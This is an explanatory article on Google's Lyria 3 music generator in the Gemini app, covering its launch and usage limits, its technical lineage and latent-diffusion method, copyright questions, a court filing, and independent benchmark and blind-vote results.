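# Google's launch of Lyria 3 music generation in the Gemini app

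## What did Google launch in February 2026?

On 18 February 2026, Google added Lyria 3, a model that generates music, to the Gemini app, the company's AI assistant for the web and phones. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, built the model. Users could now enter a prompt, such as a written description of a song, a photo or a video clip, and within seconds receive a 30-second track, either instrumental or with sung lyrics. The feature was free up to a daily limit.

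Google had worked on AI for music since 2016, but it had mostly limited its models to experimental tools or to selected musicians and video creators. The Gemini app has far more users. In *Gemini's Music Generator*, the education company DeepLearning.AI wrote that Google had opened up an audience of hundreds of millions of people through Gemini and YouTube.

### A song about plantains

Two Google product managers, Yawili and Hamed Torres (2026), announced Lyria 3 music generation in the Gemini app in *A new way to express yourself*, which includes a handful of sample requests. In one, written in three plain sentences, a nostalgic user asks for "a fun afrobeat track" for their mother about the good times of childhood and the plantains she cooked at home. Users open the tools menu, select "Create music" and describe what they want to hear, according to *Create custom soundtracks with Lyria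 3 in the Gemini app* (2026), Google's notice to users of its office software.

Those sentences specify the song's mood, subject, genre and the person it is for. They don't include lyrics, a melody, a tempo or the kind of singer, so Lyria 3 supplies these. Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), the model card (a short technical summary that developers publish alongside a model), lists lyrics as an output along with the audio. Nano Banana, Google's image generator, then makes a cover picture, and the user can download the track or send friends a link to it. The announcement includes a finished example called "Sweet Like Plantain".

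Google's other samples include a comic R&B slow jam about a sock that finds its match, and a track with lyrics that the app composes to suit the mood of photographs of a dog called Duncan on a hike. Google also suggested turning a "welcome to the team" email into a song at work and using instrumental music behind a class presentation at school. *Google just launched Lyria 3*, a trade-press report from Music Business Worldwide, adds birthday cards and a ballad sung from a pet's point of view.

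Google's Yawili and Hamed Torres wrote that the goal was not "to create a musical masterpiece" but to give people a fun way to express themselves. That description is fair for tracks such as a 30-second song about a sock, but it is also convenient for a company entering a field full of copyright disputes. The Decoder's *Google brings AI music generation to Gemini with Deepmind's Lyria 3* was sceptical of it because AI songs had already reached the streaming charts and drawn lawsuits from record labels.

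### Who could use it, and how much

Google released the feature in beta to signed-in users aged 18 and over, in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Portuguese. It launched on desktop on the day of the announcement and reached the mobile app over the next several days. The Decoder noted that Google had not specified which countries had access, although the notice for office customers describes the feature as available globally. Work accounts also had access, subject to their administrator's existing settings for generative AI in the Gemini app. Every track carries SynthID, an inaudible watermark that lets software recognise the output of Google's AI.

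The announcement offered subscribers to Google's three AI plans "higher limits" but didn't specify them. The limits are on an undated Google help page, which lists only 30-second tracks and so dates from the feature's early period. Users without a subscription could make up to 10 tracks a day, AI Plus subscribers 20, AI Pro subscribers 50, and subscribers to AI Ultra, the most expensive plan, 100. Ten tracks come to five minutes of music a day, which is plenty for birthday greetings but not much for someone who needs many attempts to get one song right.

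The limits on music were still generous by the standards of the app's other features. The same page lists no video generation for users without a subscription and only five videos a day for Ultra subscribers. Google may also change any limit without notice and, when capacity runs short, may restrict people without a Pro or Ultra plan first. A later Google help page lists no separate limit for songs. Music instead counts toward a general usage allowance, which is twice the standard amount for Plus subscribers and four times for Pro, and it is among the features that use up the allowance faster.

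The 30-second cap applied to the February version. Google moved the app to Lyria 3.5 on 4 September 2026 (Google, *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini*, 2026), and the app now offers tracks of up to three minutes.

### From MusicLM to Lyria 3

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the strength of the sound wave at one instant. At a sampling rate of 24 kHz, or 24,000 numbers per second, half a minute of single-channel music takes 720,000 numbers. A music generation model has to produce such a list from a line or two of text, and the result needs a steady beat, harmony that makes sense and a good fit with the request. To keep the task manageable, many models work on a compressed version of the sound, then convert it into a full recording.

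In January 2023, Google's *MusicLM* (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, 2023) showed one way of doing this. It presented a model that turns captions such as "a calming violin melody backed by a distorted guitar riff" into music that stays coherent for several minutes. The model represents sound as tokens, each chosen from a list of 1,024 possibilities, much as a language model represents text as pieces of words. Each second of music uses 25 tokens for long-range structure and another 600 for acoustic detail, so a 30-second clip needs 750 structure tokens and 18,000 detail tokens. One neural network generates the structure, predicting each token from the ones before it. Further networks fill in the detail in the same way, and a decoder turns the result into a sound wave.

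Getting text to steer this process was harder, because recordings with good written descriptions are scarce, and a few words rarely capture a melody, a rhythm and the timbre of several instruments at once. Agostinelli and colleagues addressed the shortage with MuLan, an existing model that places music and descriptions of music on one map, so that a techno track should land near the words "Berlin techno". During training, MusicLM received each recording's map position in place of a caption, so the team could train it on 280,000 hours (about 32 years) of music without captions. When someone uses the finished model, it receives the map position of their text and treats it the same way.

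MusicLM outperformed two earlier systems, Mubert and Riffusion, on sound quality and faithfulness to the caption in the team's own tests, which used both automatic measures and human listeners. It could also render a hummed or whistled tune in a style the user described. Because the task lacked good test material, the researchers had ten professional musicians write descriptions of about 5,500 ten-second clips, and publicly released the collection.

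On 16 November 2023, Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023) introduced the first Lyria model, which generated instrumentals and vocals together. Google tested it with YouTube in an experiment called Dream Track, which let a limited set of creators enter a topic and receive a 30-second soundtrack for a short video.

Lyria 2 followed on 24 April 2025 and was intended for professionals. Google DeepMind's *Music AI Sandbox, now with new features and broader access* (2025) describes it as part of a set of experimental tools for musicians, producers and songwriters in the United States. With these tools, musicians could describe a sound, place their own lyrics on a timeline and specify the tempo and key. They could also have the model continue an existing clip, or change the mood or genre of a single passage. MusicLM researchers Zalán Borsos and Mauro Verzetti helped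 develop Lyria 2, as did Hamed Torres, who later co-wrote the Gemini announcement.

Lyria 3 produces 48 kHz stereo audio, according to The Decoder. That is 96,000 numbers per second across two channels, four times as many as MusicLM produced with its single channel at 24 kHz. A higher sampling rate allows higher frequencies, and so a brighter, more lifelike recording, but it doesn't affect how good the song is.

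### What was new about it

Yawili and Hamed Torres claimed three improvements over the earlier Lyria models: users no longer have to provide lyrics, they have more control over elements such as style, vocals and tempo, and the tracks are more realistic and musically complex.

Automatic lyrics are the easiest of these to check, and they were less new than the announcement suggests. In 2023, Dream Track already wrote lyrics from a topic and generated a voice to sing them. Automatic lyrics were new compared with the tools around Lyria 2, where a musician supplied the words. They still matter a good deal to casual users, since hardly anyone who wants a joke song for a friend wants to write a verse and a chorus first.

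The claim of "more control" also needs qualifying, because musicians with access to Lyria 2 could already set the tempo, extend a clip and rework part of it, and Google announced no comparable editing tools for the Gemini app in February. The claim is best understood as being about how much a written prompt can determine. On realism, Google DeepMind says in the model card that Lyria 3 "improved significantly" on its predecessor in audio fidelity and follows instructions more accurately when there are lyrics. It gives no figures for either claim, and it was evaluating its own model.

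The larger change was in who could use Lyria. Lyria 3 was the first version that any adult with a Google account could open from a single menu item. Android Authority slightly overstated the contrast when it described earlier versions as limited to experimental tools such as MusicFX, because Lyria 2 already powered a YouTube tool that turns spoken dialogue into a soundtrack, as Music Business Worldwide points out.

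### Suno and Udio

Google was late to this market. Its best-known competitor, the start-up Suno, also makes songs from written descriptions, with a free basic tier and more features for subscribers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches Lyria 3 music generation model* (2026), Suno raised $250 million in November 2025, and its paid plans include a virtual audio workstation for reworking generated tracks by hand. Udio, another start-up, has a similar song generator. In February 2026, The Decoder considered Suno the only widely available high-quality option and found Udio still online but apparently no longer improving.

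SiliconANGLE expected the Gemini feature to put more pressure on companies like Suno, but said Google could still add longer tracks and editing functions, among other things. Google's tool was therefore weaker at launch for people who wanted to finish a whole song. Its advantage was that people already had the Gemini app and could make a track there without signing up for anything.

### The two copyrights in a song

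Most disputes over AI music depend on the distinction between a song's two copyrights. One protects the composition, meaning the music and the words. The songwriter owns it first and often assigns it to a music publisher or shares it with one. The other protects the sound recording, a particular performance of that composition stored on a disc or in a file, and commonly belongs to a record label. A band that records a cover version of somebody else's song needs a licence for the composition but not for the original recording, because it makes its own.

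The distinction between recordings and compositions also applies to music generators. A company that copies a commercial recording to train a model also copies the composition, so two different owners may object. A generated track that sets a famous melody to a new voice and new instruments could infringe the composition without containing any of the original recording. Record labels mainly defend recordings, while collecting societies, which license works and gather royalties for songwriters and publishers, defend compositions. Independent musicians who write, perform and release their own songs often hold both rights. In its announcement, Google addressed these issues in general terms, saying it had been "very mindful of copyright and partner agreements" when it trained Lyria 3.

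## How does Lyria 3 turn a prompt or a photo into a song?

Google has published one sentence on the architecture of Lyria 3. Google DeepMind writes in the model card that the model "utilizes latent diffusion, applied to temporal audio latents". Latents are compressed numerical representations, here of sound, and "temporal" suggests that they are ordered in time, like the frames of a film. Latent diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, to produce the latents. A decoder then turns them into a recording.

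Image and video generators commonly use the same method, and several research groups have written detailed papers on how they applied it to music. These papers explain the general process but not the particulars of Lyria 3, for which Google has given no equations, network sizes or compression rates.

### Compressing the recording

Thirty seconds of stereo sound at 48 kHz takes 48,000 × 2 × 30 numbers, or 2.88 million. Most of them describe changes in the sound wave far shorter than any note or drumbeat, so a model that generated them one by one would use most of its computation on fine detail and little on the tune. Latent diffusion avoids this with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a recording into a much shorter list of numbers, called the latent representation, and the decoder rebuilds the recording from that list. Training adjusts both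 networks until the rebuilt recording sounds close to the original.

*YuE2* (2026), a paper from a group of universities and companies, describes a song generator that represents each second of sound as 25 frames of 64 numbers each. Thirty seconds therefore take 25 × 64 × 30 numbers, or 48,000, which is 60 times fewer than the recording contains. Lyria 3's figures could be quite different. *Diffusion Timbre Transfer Via Mutual Information Guided Inpainting* (2026) uses the Music2Latent2 encoder, which produces only 11.7 frames a second, also of 64 numbers. It would reduce the same half-minute to about 22,500 numbers, 128 times fewer than the original.

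Stronger compression reduces the amount of data the generator has to produce, but the decoder then has to fill in more missing detail, and its quality limits how good a song can sound. Good latents still keep musical information in a usable form. The timbre transfer researchers analysed which parts of the Music2Latent2 representation mainly carry timbre and which carry the structure of the music, so they could change the sound of an instrument while preserving what it plays.

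The diffusion model never handles sound. In the accompaniment system from *Towards Real-Time Human-AI Musical Co-Performance* (2026), for example, a ready-made autoencoder converts audio into latents, the diffusion model works only on those latents, and the autoencoder converts the result back into audio.

Google probably built Lyria 3 in a similar way, judging by its video generator, Veo. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* uses the same phrase, "temporal audio latents", for a video's soundtrack, and says an autoencoder produces them. Google's *Veo*, which covers the previous version, describes the part that removes the noise as a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Neither document mentions Lyria, so both are only hints about how Google tends to build such systems.

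### Learning to remove noise

During training, the model sees real recordings that the developers have deliberately spoiled. *YuE2* gives the recipe as a formula. Let z₀ be the latents of a real recording and ε a list of random numbers of the same length. Choose a value t between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε

The mixture is the untouched music at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. Suppose one number in the latents is 0.8, the noise drawn for it is −0.4, and t is 0.25. The mixture is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5.

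The network receives the whole mixture, the value of t and a text description of the song. It has to predict the difference between the noise and the music, ε − z₀, which in this example is −1.2. A correct prediction is enough to recover the original, because 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) is 0.8 again. The training objective measures how far off the predictions are:

L = average of [ v(zₜ, t, y) − (ε − z₀) ]²

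Here v is the network's prediction and y is the text, including any lyrics. The average runs over every number in the latents, and training repeats the exercise with many recordings, noise samples and values of t, each time adjusting the network to make L smaller. (YuE2's network also receives a musical plan that the model has written beforehand.)

The formula has no term for melody or rhythm. The network learns them because they improve its guesses. When there is little noise, the beat and the singer are still clear and only fine detail needs restoring. When there is a lot, almost nothing of the recording survives, so the network must rely on the description and on what songs of that kind usually sound like.

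YuE2's version of the method, flow matching, is closely related to the original diffusion technique. Other diffusion models mix music and noise in different proportions, or predict the noise instead of the difference between the two. Google hasn't published the formula or objective it used for Lyria 3.

### From noise to a song

To generate a song, the model starts at t = 1 with only random numbers. It predicts the difference between noise and music, subtracts a fraction of that prediction, and repeats with the slightly cleaner result. With eight equal steps, it subtracts an eighth of the current prediction each time.

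The model can't turn noise into a song in one step, because a request such as "a fun afrobeat track" fits countless songs. Given pure noise, a network trained on squared errors does best by predicting something like the average of all those songs, which would sound indistinct. A small step toward that average leaves a faint trace of some particular song. The trace narrows the next prediction, and by the last few steps the model is mostly filling in detail.

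More steps take more computing, so developers try to use few. The fast version of ACE-Step 1.5, a music model with latents of the same dimensions as YuE2's, needs eight. *DEMON* (Fosdick, 2026) turned it into a live instrument that generates more than eleven one-minute pieces a second on one consumer graphics card. A few seconds' wait for a 30-second song in the Gemini app is therefore unremarkable for this kind of model. Google hasn't disclosed how many steps Lyria 3 takes.

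The random start also explains why the same request can produce a different song each time. Google warns in its developer guide, *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*, that results may vary between calls even when the prompt stays the same.

A description given to the network may have only a weak effect, so many systems amplify it. In training, YuE2's developers sometimes withheld the text or the lyrics, which taught the network to make predictions with and without them. At generation time such a model can make both predictions and exaggerate the gap between them:

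v = v(without text) + w · [ v(with text) − v(without text) ]

With w = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A larger w pushes the song further from music in general and closer to, say, afrobeat, usually with some loss of variety. Developers call this classifier-free guidance. Google has used it in another music model, Magenta RealTime, but hasn't said whether Lyria 3 uses it.

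### Captions, examples and feedback

Google DeepMind trained Lyria 3 on audio it had annotated with captions "at different levels of detail", whereas MusicLM trained on music without captions. The model card doesn't include an example, but the same recording might have one caption that just says "afrobeat" and another that describes its tempo, horns and singer in a full sentence. Training on both should prepare a model to handle detailed prompts as well as ones only three words long.

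Google doesn't say who or what wrote Lyria 3's captions. The *Veo 3 Model Card* describes that model's captions in nearly the same words and adds that "multiple Gemini models" helped produce them. Machine-written captions would also be practical for a large music collection, but the Lyria 3 card doesn't say whether Google used them.

Before training, Google DeepMind removed duplicates and filtered the data for safety and quality. Removing duplicates helps because a model trained on the same recording hundreds of times is more likely to memorise it. The model card is much vaguer about where the recordings came from.

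The card then lists three kinds of training without explaining them. One of them, "conditional pre-training", appears in a list of measures against risk, so it seems to have its usual meaning from work on language models, which is labelling training material as, for example, acceptable or harmful so that developers can later ask for the acceptable kind. The term could also mean that the model learned to generate music from captions.

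Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples that show the desired behaviour. In "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback", people score or compare the model's output, and training makes highly rated results more likely. The "critic" is presumably a second model that scores output automatically, which is cheaper than hiring listeners.

*Gemini's Music Generator* presents pretraining, fine-tuning and feedback as the three phases of Lyria 3's training. That order is reasonable, but Google DeepMind lists them in its model card under "Risks and Mitigations", alongside filters and watermarking. It is therefore unclear how much the feedback was meant to improve the music and how much it was meant to prevent offensive lyrics. Google DeepMind also doesn't specify in the card which parts of the system went through each phase.

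### Writing the lyrics and planning the song

Removing noise from audio latents produces only sound, but Lyria 3 also returns its lyrics as text, so the system almost certainly includes a language model or something that does the same job. In the card, Google DeepMind calls Lyria 3 a "music generation system", a term that could cover several components.

According to the developer guide, Lyria 3.5 plans the structure of a song, such as its intro, verses, chorus and bridge, before generating any audio. Developers who use the 30-second model, Lyria 3 Clip, receive the lyrics and song structure along with the audio. The guide doesn't explain how the plan reaches the part of the system that makes the audio.

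Results from YuE2 suggest that planning a song before generating it could improve the result. That model first writes a readable score with melody, chords, key and tempo, then generates sound to match. Its developers compared songs made with and without this step, using the same trained model and prompts. Experts preferred the overall quality of the planned version in 49.3% of judgements and the unplanned one in 34.6%, with the rest tied. The advantage is clear but modest, and a score specifies much more than an outline of verses and choruses.

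Developers can also supply parts of the plan. They can paste in their own lyrics and mark the sections with tags such as [Verse], [Chorus] and [Bridge]. They can use timestamps to ask, for example, for a soft beat in the first ten seconds, a piano and a singer from 0:10 and the full band from 0:30. They can also name instruments, a key such as G major or a tempo in beats per minute. Lyria 3 generates lyrics in the language of the prompt.

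Such controls suit a model that works on the whole timeline at once. In YuE2, each step updates every frame of the song in parallel, so the opening can depend on what comes later. If Lyria 3 works the same way, an instruction about the last ten seconds can shape the build-up to them. The model may not follow these instructions exactly, however. It has learned to follow text, but no part of the published method forces the piano to enter at exactly 0:10.

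Developers also can't refine a clip through a series of prompts, according to Google's guide. A developer who likes everything except the drums has to change the request and generate a new song, which will probably change the parts they liked as well.

### What happens to a photo

Google's documents are inconsistent about whether the model accepts images. The card lists text as the only input, but Google DeepMind's product page invites people to upload an image and "ask Lyria to transform it" into a track. The developer pages for the later versions, *Lyria 3 Pro Preview* and *Lyria 3.5*, list text and images as inputs, and the guide allows up to ten images with a prompt. None of these pages lists video, which the Gemini app accepts.

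According to *Gemini's Music Generator*, the Gemini app converts images and videos into text and passes the text to Lyria 3. That would fit the model card, and Gemini can describe pictures, but neither the card nor the developer pages describe this step. The launch text, reprinted in Tech Buzz Ireland's *Gemini app*, promises only that Gemini will "translate" an idea or a photo into a track.

The contradiction may arise because Google uses the name "Lyria 3" for two different things. In the model card, it could mean the part that turns text into music, while on the developer pages it could mean a complete service with a language model in front. The input limit of 131,072 tokens listed on both developer pages supports this reading. Limits of that size, enough for a whole novel, are common for language models, but a music generator has no obvious use for so much text. This explanation is an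 inference from published specifications, and Google hasn't confirmed it.

If this account is right, Gemini turns the photographs of Duncan the dog on a hike into a few sentences before any music is made. It might note a happy dog, a forest path and autumn light, then ask for a cheerful acoustic song and perhaps draft some lyrics. Anything missing from the description could not affect the music. A model that took in the image directly could respond to colours or composition that were never described.

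It is also unclear which model writes the lyrics. The card lists lyrics among Lyria 3's outputs, but Google says in its launch material that the app composes lyrics to match a photo. Both could be true if a Gemini model writes the lyrics and Google counts that model as part of the Lyria system.

### Lyria RealTime and the court filing

Some of Google's music models don't use diffusion. *Live Music Models* (Lyria Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced two that play continuously while the user steers them. Lyria RealTime runs on Google's servers, and Magenta RealTime is a smaller, related model that anyone can download and run.

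Magenta RealTime and Lyria RealTime both predict audio tokens, much as MusicLM did. Magenta RealTime generates music in two-second chunks, using 400 tokens per second. It chooses the tokens based on a compressed version of the previous ten seconds and a numerical summary of the style the user wants. Users can blend styles by averaging these summaries. For example, averaging "techno" and "flute" gives something close to "techno flute". Lyria RealTime adds controls for tempo, key, brightness and density, and lets users switch groups of instruments on and off.

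With this design, a new instruction can take two seconds or more to have an effect, and the models can't directly use anything they played more than ten seconds earlier. The Lyria Team acknowledges that the models therefore can't create longer song structures automatically. Fosdick adds that such a system never revises tokens once it has committed to them. A diffusion model that works on the whole clip can match a closing chorus to the opening one, but the listener can't hear any of the clip until the model finishes it.

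The difference between these designs became an issue in court. In June 2026, Google (2026) asked a federal court in Illinois to dismiss a lawsuit by independent musicians. In disputing one of their claims, that it had extracted "voiceprints" from their recordings, Google referred to "the publicly available open-source model sharing Lyria's architecture". Later in the filing, it discussed Magenta RealTime by name. Music Business Worldwide, in *Google moves to dismiss indie artists' lawsuit over Lyria 3 AI training*, described Magenta RealTime as sharing Lyria's architecture.

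This seems to conflict with the model card, which describes Lyria 3 as a latent diffusion model, whereas Magenta RealTime predicts tokens. The Lyria Team's own paper, *Live Music Models*, treats the two approaches as separate families.

The filing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the phrase comes in a sentence about what the musicians allege, and a defendant at this stage typically argues that a case fails even if the allegations are true. Google also summarises the musicians' account of its training process, in which recordings are turned into tokens that a model learns to predict, but it doesn't confirm that Lyria 3 works this way. It also quotes their description of Magenta RealTime as an "open-weights cousin" of Lyria RealTime. The claim of a shared architecture is correct for those two models, because the Lyria Team states that they have the same general design.

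"Lyria" in the filing may therefore refer to the whole family of models, or Google's lawyers may have been imprecise. Lyria 3 could also be a hybrid like YuE2, which first predicts tokens for its score and a rough musical outline, then generates the sound by flow matching. That design would partly fit both statements, but no Google document describes it. The model card deserves more weight than a phrase in a legal argument because it is a technical statement about Lyria 3 in particular.

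### What Google hasn't disclosed

Google's pages list different sampling rates for its Lyria models. *Lyria 3 Pro Preview* lists 48 kHz, the same figure The Decoder gave for Lyria 3. The page for Lyria 3.5 lists 44.1 kHz, and the developer guide lists that rate for both Lyria 3.5 and the 30-second Lyria 3 Clip. At the lower rate, half a minute of stereo takes about 2.65 million numbers instead of 2.88 million. Listeners shouldn't notice the difference, because a recording can hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, and half of either rate is above the roughly 20 kHz that people can hear. The rates may differ because Google changed the model or because it converts the sound before delivering the file.

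The gaps in the rest of the specification are larger, as a comparison with two better-documented systems shows.

| | YuE2 | Magenta RealTime | Lyria 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it makes sound | Flow matching, after writing a score | Predicts tokens in two-second chunks | Latent diffusion |
| Compressed form of one second | 25 frames of 64 numbers | 25 frames of 16 tokens | Not published |
| Size of the model | About 3.6 billion parameters | About 760 million parameters | Not published |
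| Amount of training music | About 346,000 hours | About 190,000 hours | Not published |

A neural network's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Google DeepMind says it trained Lyria 3 on its own Tensor Processing Unit chips, but not how many it used or for how long. It also hasn't identified the model that writes the lyrics or the critic that scored the output.

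Some of this secrecy is ordinary commercial practice, and most Gemini app users don't need a parameter count. But it limits outside researchers, who can only prompt Lyria 3 and study the songs it produces. With Magenta RealTime, they can download the model, examine its parameters and retrain it.

It is also hard to tell what has changed since February. The model card covers "Lyria 3 and subsequent versions", but its last listed update was in March 2026, four months before Lyria 3.5 came out. If Google kept the same architecture, the sentence about latent diffusion still applies to the model now in the Gemini app. The developer pages for Lyria 3.5 describe what the model accepts and produces, but not how it generates the sound.

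## How good is the music, as far as it has been measured?

Google DeepMind tested Lyria 3 before releasing it but published no scores. Independent evidence comes from an academic benchmark, rankings based on blind votes and a few reviews by journalists. The benchmark and the reviews cover the version Google launched in February, but the rankings list only its successors.

### Google's own evaluation

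According to the model card, Google DeepMind developed its tests with music experts and used human judges and automatic measures. It tested whether the model could represent genres, moods and instruments across a broad range of prompts, including some that differed from its training material. The company evaluated music quality and aesthetics, vocal quality, audio fidelity, and how closely a track follows its prompt. It also sampled several other music models for comparison but names only Lyria 2.

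The only published results are Google DeepMind's claims that Lyria 3 has better audio fidelity than Lyria 2 and, for songs with lyrics, follows prompts more accurately. The company also tested music quality and vocal quality but doesn't give the results. It gives no comparison with any model other than Lyria 2, and doesn't say how many people listened. The missing results may have been disappointing, or the company may have left them out to keep the document short.

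Some of what listeners judge is hard to express as a number. The Google AI: Release Notes podcast episode *Inside Lyria 3, Google's music generation model*, which featured three members of the Lyria team, covered the importance of "vibe" in human evaluations.

Google gave similarly few figures for the latest version, Lyria 3.5. In July, Google (2026) promised that it would bring more complex melodies, better lyrics and more expressive singing with improved pronunciation. In September, Google called it "our best-sounding music generation model". In *谷歌AI音乐再升级* (2026), Li Dan reported for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that Google had published no new benchmark results with the July release.

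### TTM-Bench

The most detailed independent test of Lyria 3 relies on software rather than listeners. *TTM-Bench* (Adorni, Papandrea and colleagues, September 2026) compared 13 music generators by having each try to match the general character of existing recordings. Nine were open models and four were commercial services: Lyria 2, Lyria 3, Stable Audio 2.5 and Stable Audio 3. The test didn't include Suno.

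The researchers chose 100 commercially released tracks that varied in decade, genre and tempo, and extracted 46 attributes from each. For each track, a language model turned the attributes that a given system could use into ten differently worded prompts. The team kept the five that best matched the original recording, and each system made four 30-second clips per prompt. With 100 tracks, 13 systems, five prompts and four clips per prompt, that gave 26,000 clips, including 2,000 from Lyria 3. A separate program then removed any vocals from the clips and the original tracks so that differences in singing would affect the comparison less.

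Each clip received three scores. Semantic alignment (SA) measures how well the sound fits the words of the prompt, using CLAP, a model that places text and audio on one map much as MuLan did for MusicLM. Genre alignment (GA) measures how similar the clip and the original track look to three automatic genre classifiers. Descriptor alignment (DA) is half timbre, which the software sorts into warm, bright or harsh, and half tempo. A weighted sum combines them:

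score = 0.40 × SA + 0.35 × GA + 0.25 × DA

Lyria 3's weighted score is 0.40 × 0.460 + 0.35 × 0.665 + 0.25 × 0.868 = 0.634. This score is only meaningful in comparison with other systems' scores, and doesn't mean the music is 63.4% as good as a perfect song.

| System | SA | GA | DA | Combined score | Seconds per clip | Price per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyria 3 | 0.460 | 0.665 | 0.868 | 0.634 | 11.6 | $0.04 |
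| Stable Audio 2.5 | 0.476 | 0.676 | 0.829 | 0.634 | 5.6 | $0.20 |
| Stable Audio 3 | 0.476 | 0.662 | 0.834 | 0.631 | 9.8 | $0.26 |
| Lyria 2 | 0.380 | 0.647 | 0.827 | 0.585 | 36.4 | $0.10 |

Lyria 3 had the highest descriptor score of all 13 systems, but overall it tied with both versions of Stable Audio. The researchers used bootstrapping to test how much the results depended on the choice of tracks. They redrew the set of 100 at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores each time. In 95% of the redraws, the difference between Stable Audio 2.5 and Lyria 3 fell between −0.012 and 0.013, so a slightly different set of tracks could have put either one ahead.

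The improvement over Lyria 2 is much larger, at 0.049. About two-thirds of it comes from semantic alignment, which rose from 0.380 to 0.460. That broadly supports Google's claim that Lyria 3 follows prompts better, although Google made the claim about songs with lyrics and this test removed the singing. The best open model, MusicGen Large, scored 0.541.

Lyria 3 was also about three times as fast as its predecessor and the cheapest of the four commercial services. Stable Audio 2.5 took half as long but cost five times as much. The researchers timed ten requests per system, from sending each request to receiving usable audio. Because they reached both Lyria models through fal.ai, an outside service that hosts AI models, the times may include queues and network delays as well as generation.

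TTM-Bench can't show whether Lyria 3's singing and lyrics are good or whether anyone enjoys its music. Its formula doesn't measure melody, harmony or sound quality, so a dull track with the right genre, tempo and timbre could score very well. The researchers also used CLAP to select the prompts, so a single model's match scores influence both the choice of prompts and the largest part of the score. Changing the weights in the formula had little effect on the ranking, but Adorni and colleagues acknowledge they still need to check the weights against human judgements.

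### Blind votes

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranks music generators by asking people which of two tracks they prefer. Both tracks come from the same prompt, and voters don't know which models made them. According to its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, voters must listen to at least ten seconds of each track, and the company adjusts all tracks to a similar loudness so that louder ones have no advantage. It ranks instrumentals and songs with vocals separately. In the vocal ranking, each model writes its own lyrics, so voters also judge the lyrics and singing, which TTM-Bench left out.

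The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* and Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*.

| Model | Songs with vocals | Instrumentals |
|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1144 (1st) | Not listed |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 (2nd) | Not listed |
| Suno V5.5 | Not listed | 1171 (2nd) |
| Mureka V9 | 1063 (4th) | 1177 (1st) |
| Lyria 3.5 | 1051 (5th) | 1085 (7th) |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 1048 (6th) | 1102 (6th) |
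| Lyria 3 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Lyria 2 | Not listed | 1000 (15th) |

The two columns date from different times. The vocal ranking uses a statistical method that Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026. The instrumental ranking is probably from September, since it includes Lyria 3.5 but not Suno v6, which launched on 9 September (Axios, *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026). Scores can't be compared across the columns, because each ranking sets a different model at 1000 as its reference point. Lyria 3 Pro's higher instrumental score therefore doesn't mean that it is better at instrumentals than at vocals.

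The original Lyria 3 appears in neither ranking. Its 30-second limit wouldn't rule it out, because Artificial Analysis accepts models that produce tracks of a fixed length. The votes are for later versions, so they are only indirect evidence of how good the launch version was.

#### What a 93-point gap means

The scores are Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The gap between two ratings, d, predicts how often one side will win:

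expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suno v6 leads Lyria 3.5 by 93 points in the vocal ranking. By the Elo formula, listeners should therefore prefer Suno's song in about 63 of 100 pairs (1 / (1 + 10^(−93/400)) ≈ 0.63).

The 400 in the formula is an assumption, taken from the usual chess value. Artificial Analysis finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, then converts them to what it calls an "Elo-like range" without giving the scale. The published margins of error, about 18 points either way, fit the assumption because they are close to what a 400-point scale would produce with some 3,000 votes per model.

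Many casual users will be choosing between free products, where the comparison is similar. Suno v6-mini, which Axios describes as the free model, leads Lyria 3.5 by 81 points, so listeners would be expected to prefer it 61% of the time.

#### Progress between versions

The votes give little support to Google's description of Lyria 3.5 as its best-sounding model. In the vocal ranking, it is only three points above Lyria 3 Pro, well within the margin of error, even though Google had advertised better lyrics and singing. In the instrumental ranking, it is 17 points below Lyria 3 Pro. Progress since Lyria 2 is much clearer. Lyria 3 Pro leads Lyria 2 by 102 points on instrumentals, so voters would be expected to prefer it 64% of the time.

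Who votes also seems to matter. *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reproduces an older vocal ranking in which Lyria 3 Pro was eighth with 1,082 points. MiniMax Music 2.6, a Chinese competitor, was nine points ahead of it in that ranking but is 50 points behind it in the newer one. Artificial Analysis now counts only votes from evaluators it has vetted, whereas the older instrumental page refers to votes from users. Artificial Analysis may also have changed its prompts. Suno's lead over the best Lyria model was about the same in both vocal rankings, at 88 points in the older one and 93 in the newer, so that lead looks more reliable than the order of the models in the middle.

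*Qwen-Music Technical Report* also describes the vocal ranking as one of English-language systems. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well Lyria sings in the other seven languages the Gemini app supported at launch.

### Tests by other developers

Developers of competing models have published several detailed listening tests and benchmarks in 2026, but they generally compare their models with Suno, not Lyria. In the Qwen team's blind tests, professional listeners preferred Qwen-Music to Suno V5 55.4% of the time and to Suno V5.5 50.3% of the time, which is effectively a draw. The team also compared Qwen-Music with versions of Mureka and MiniMax. In *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used automatic measures to compare their model with systems from the same three companies. *YuE2* covers eight models from those companies, including five from Suno,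 and none from Google.

These developers' models do appear alongside Lyria in the Artificial Analysis rankings. StepAudio 3 Music scored 1113 on instrumentals and Lyria 3 Pro scored 1102, a difference too small to show which is better. In the older vocal ranking, Qwen-Music, entered under the name JazzCat, was 34 points ahead of Lyria 3 Pro, so listeners would be expected to prefer it in about 55% of comparisons between the two.

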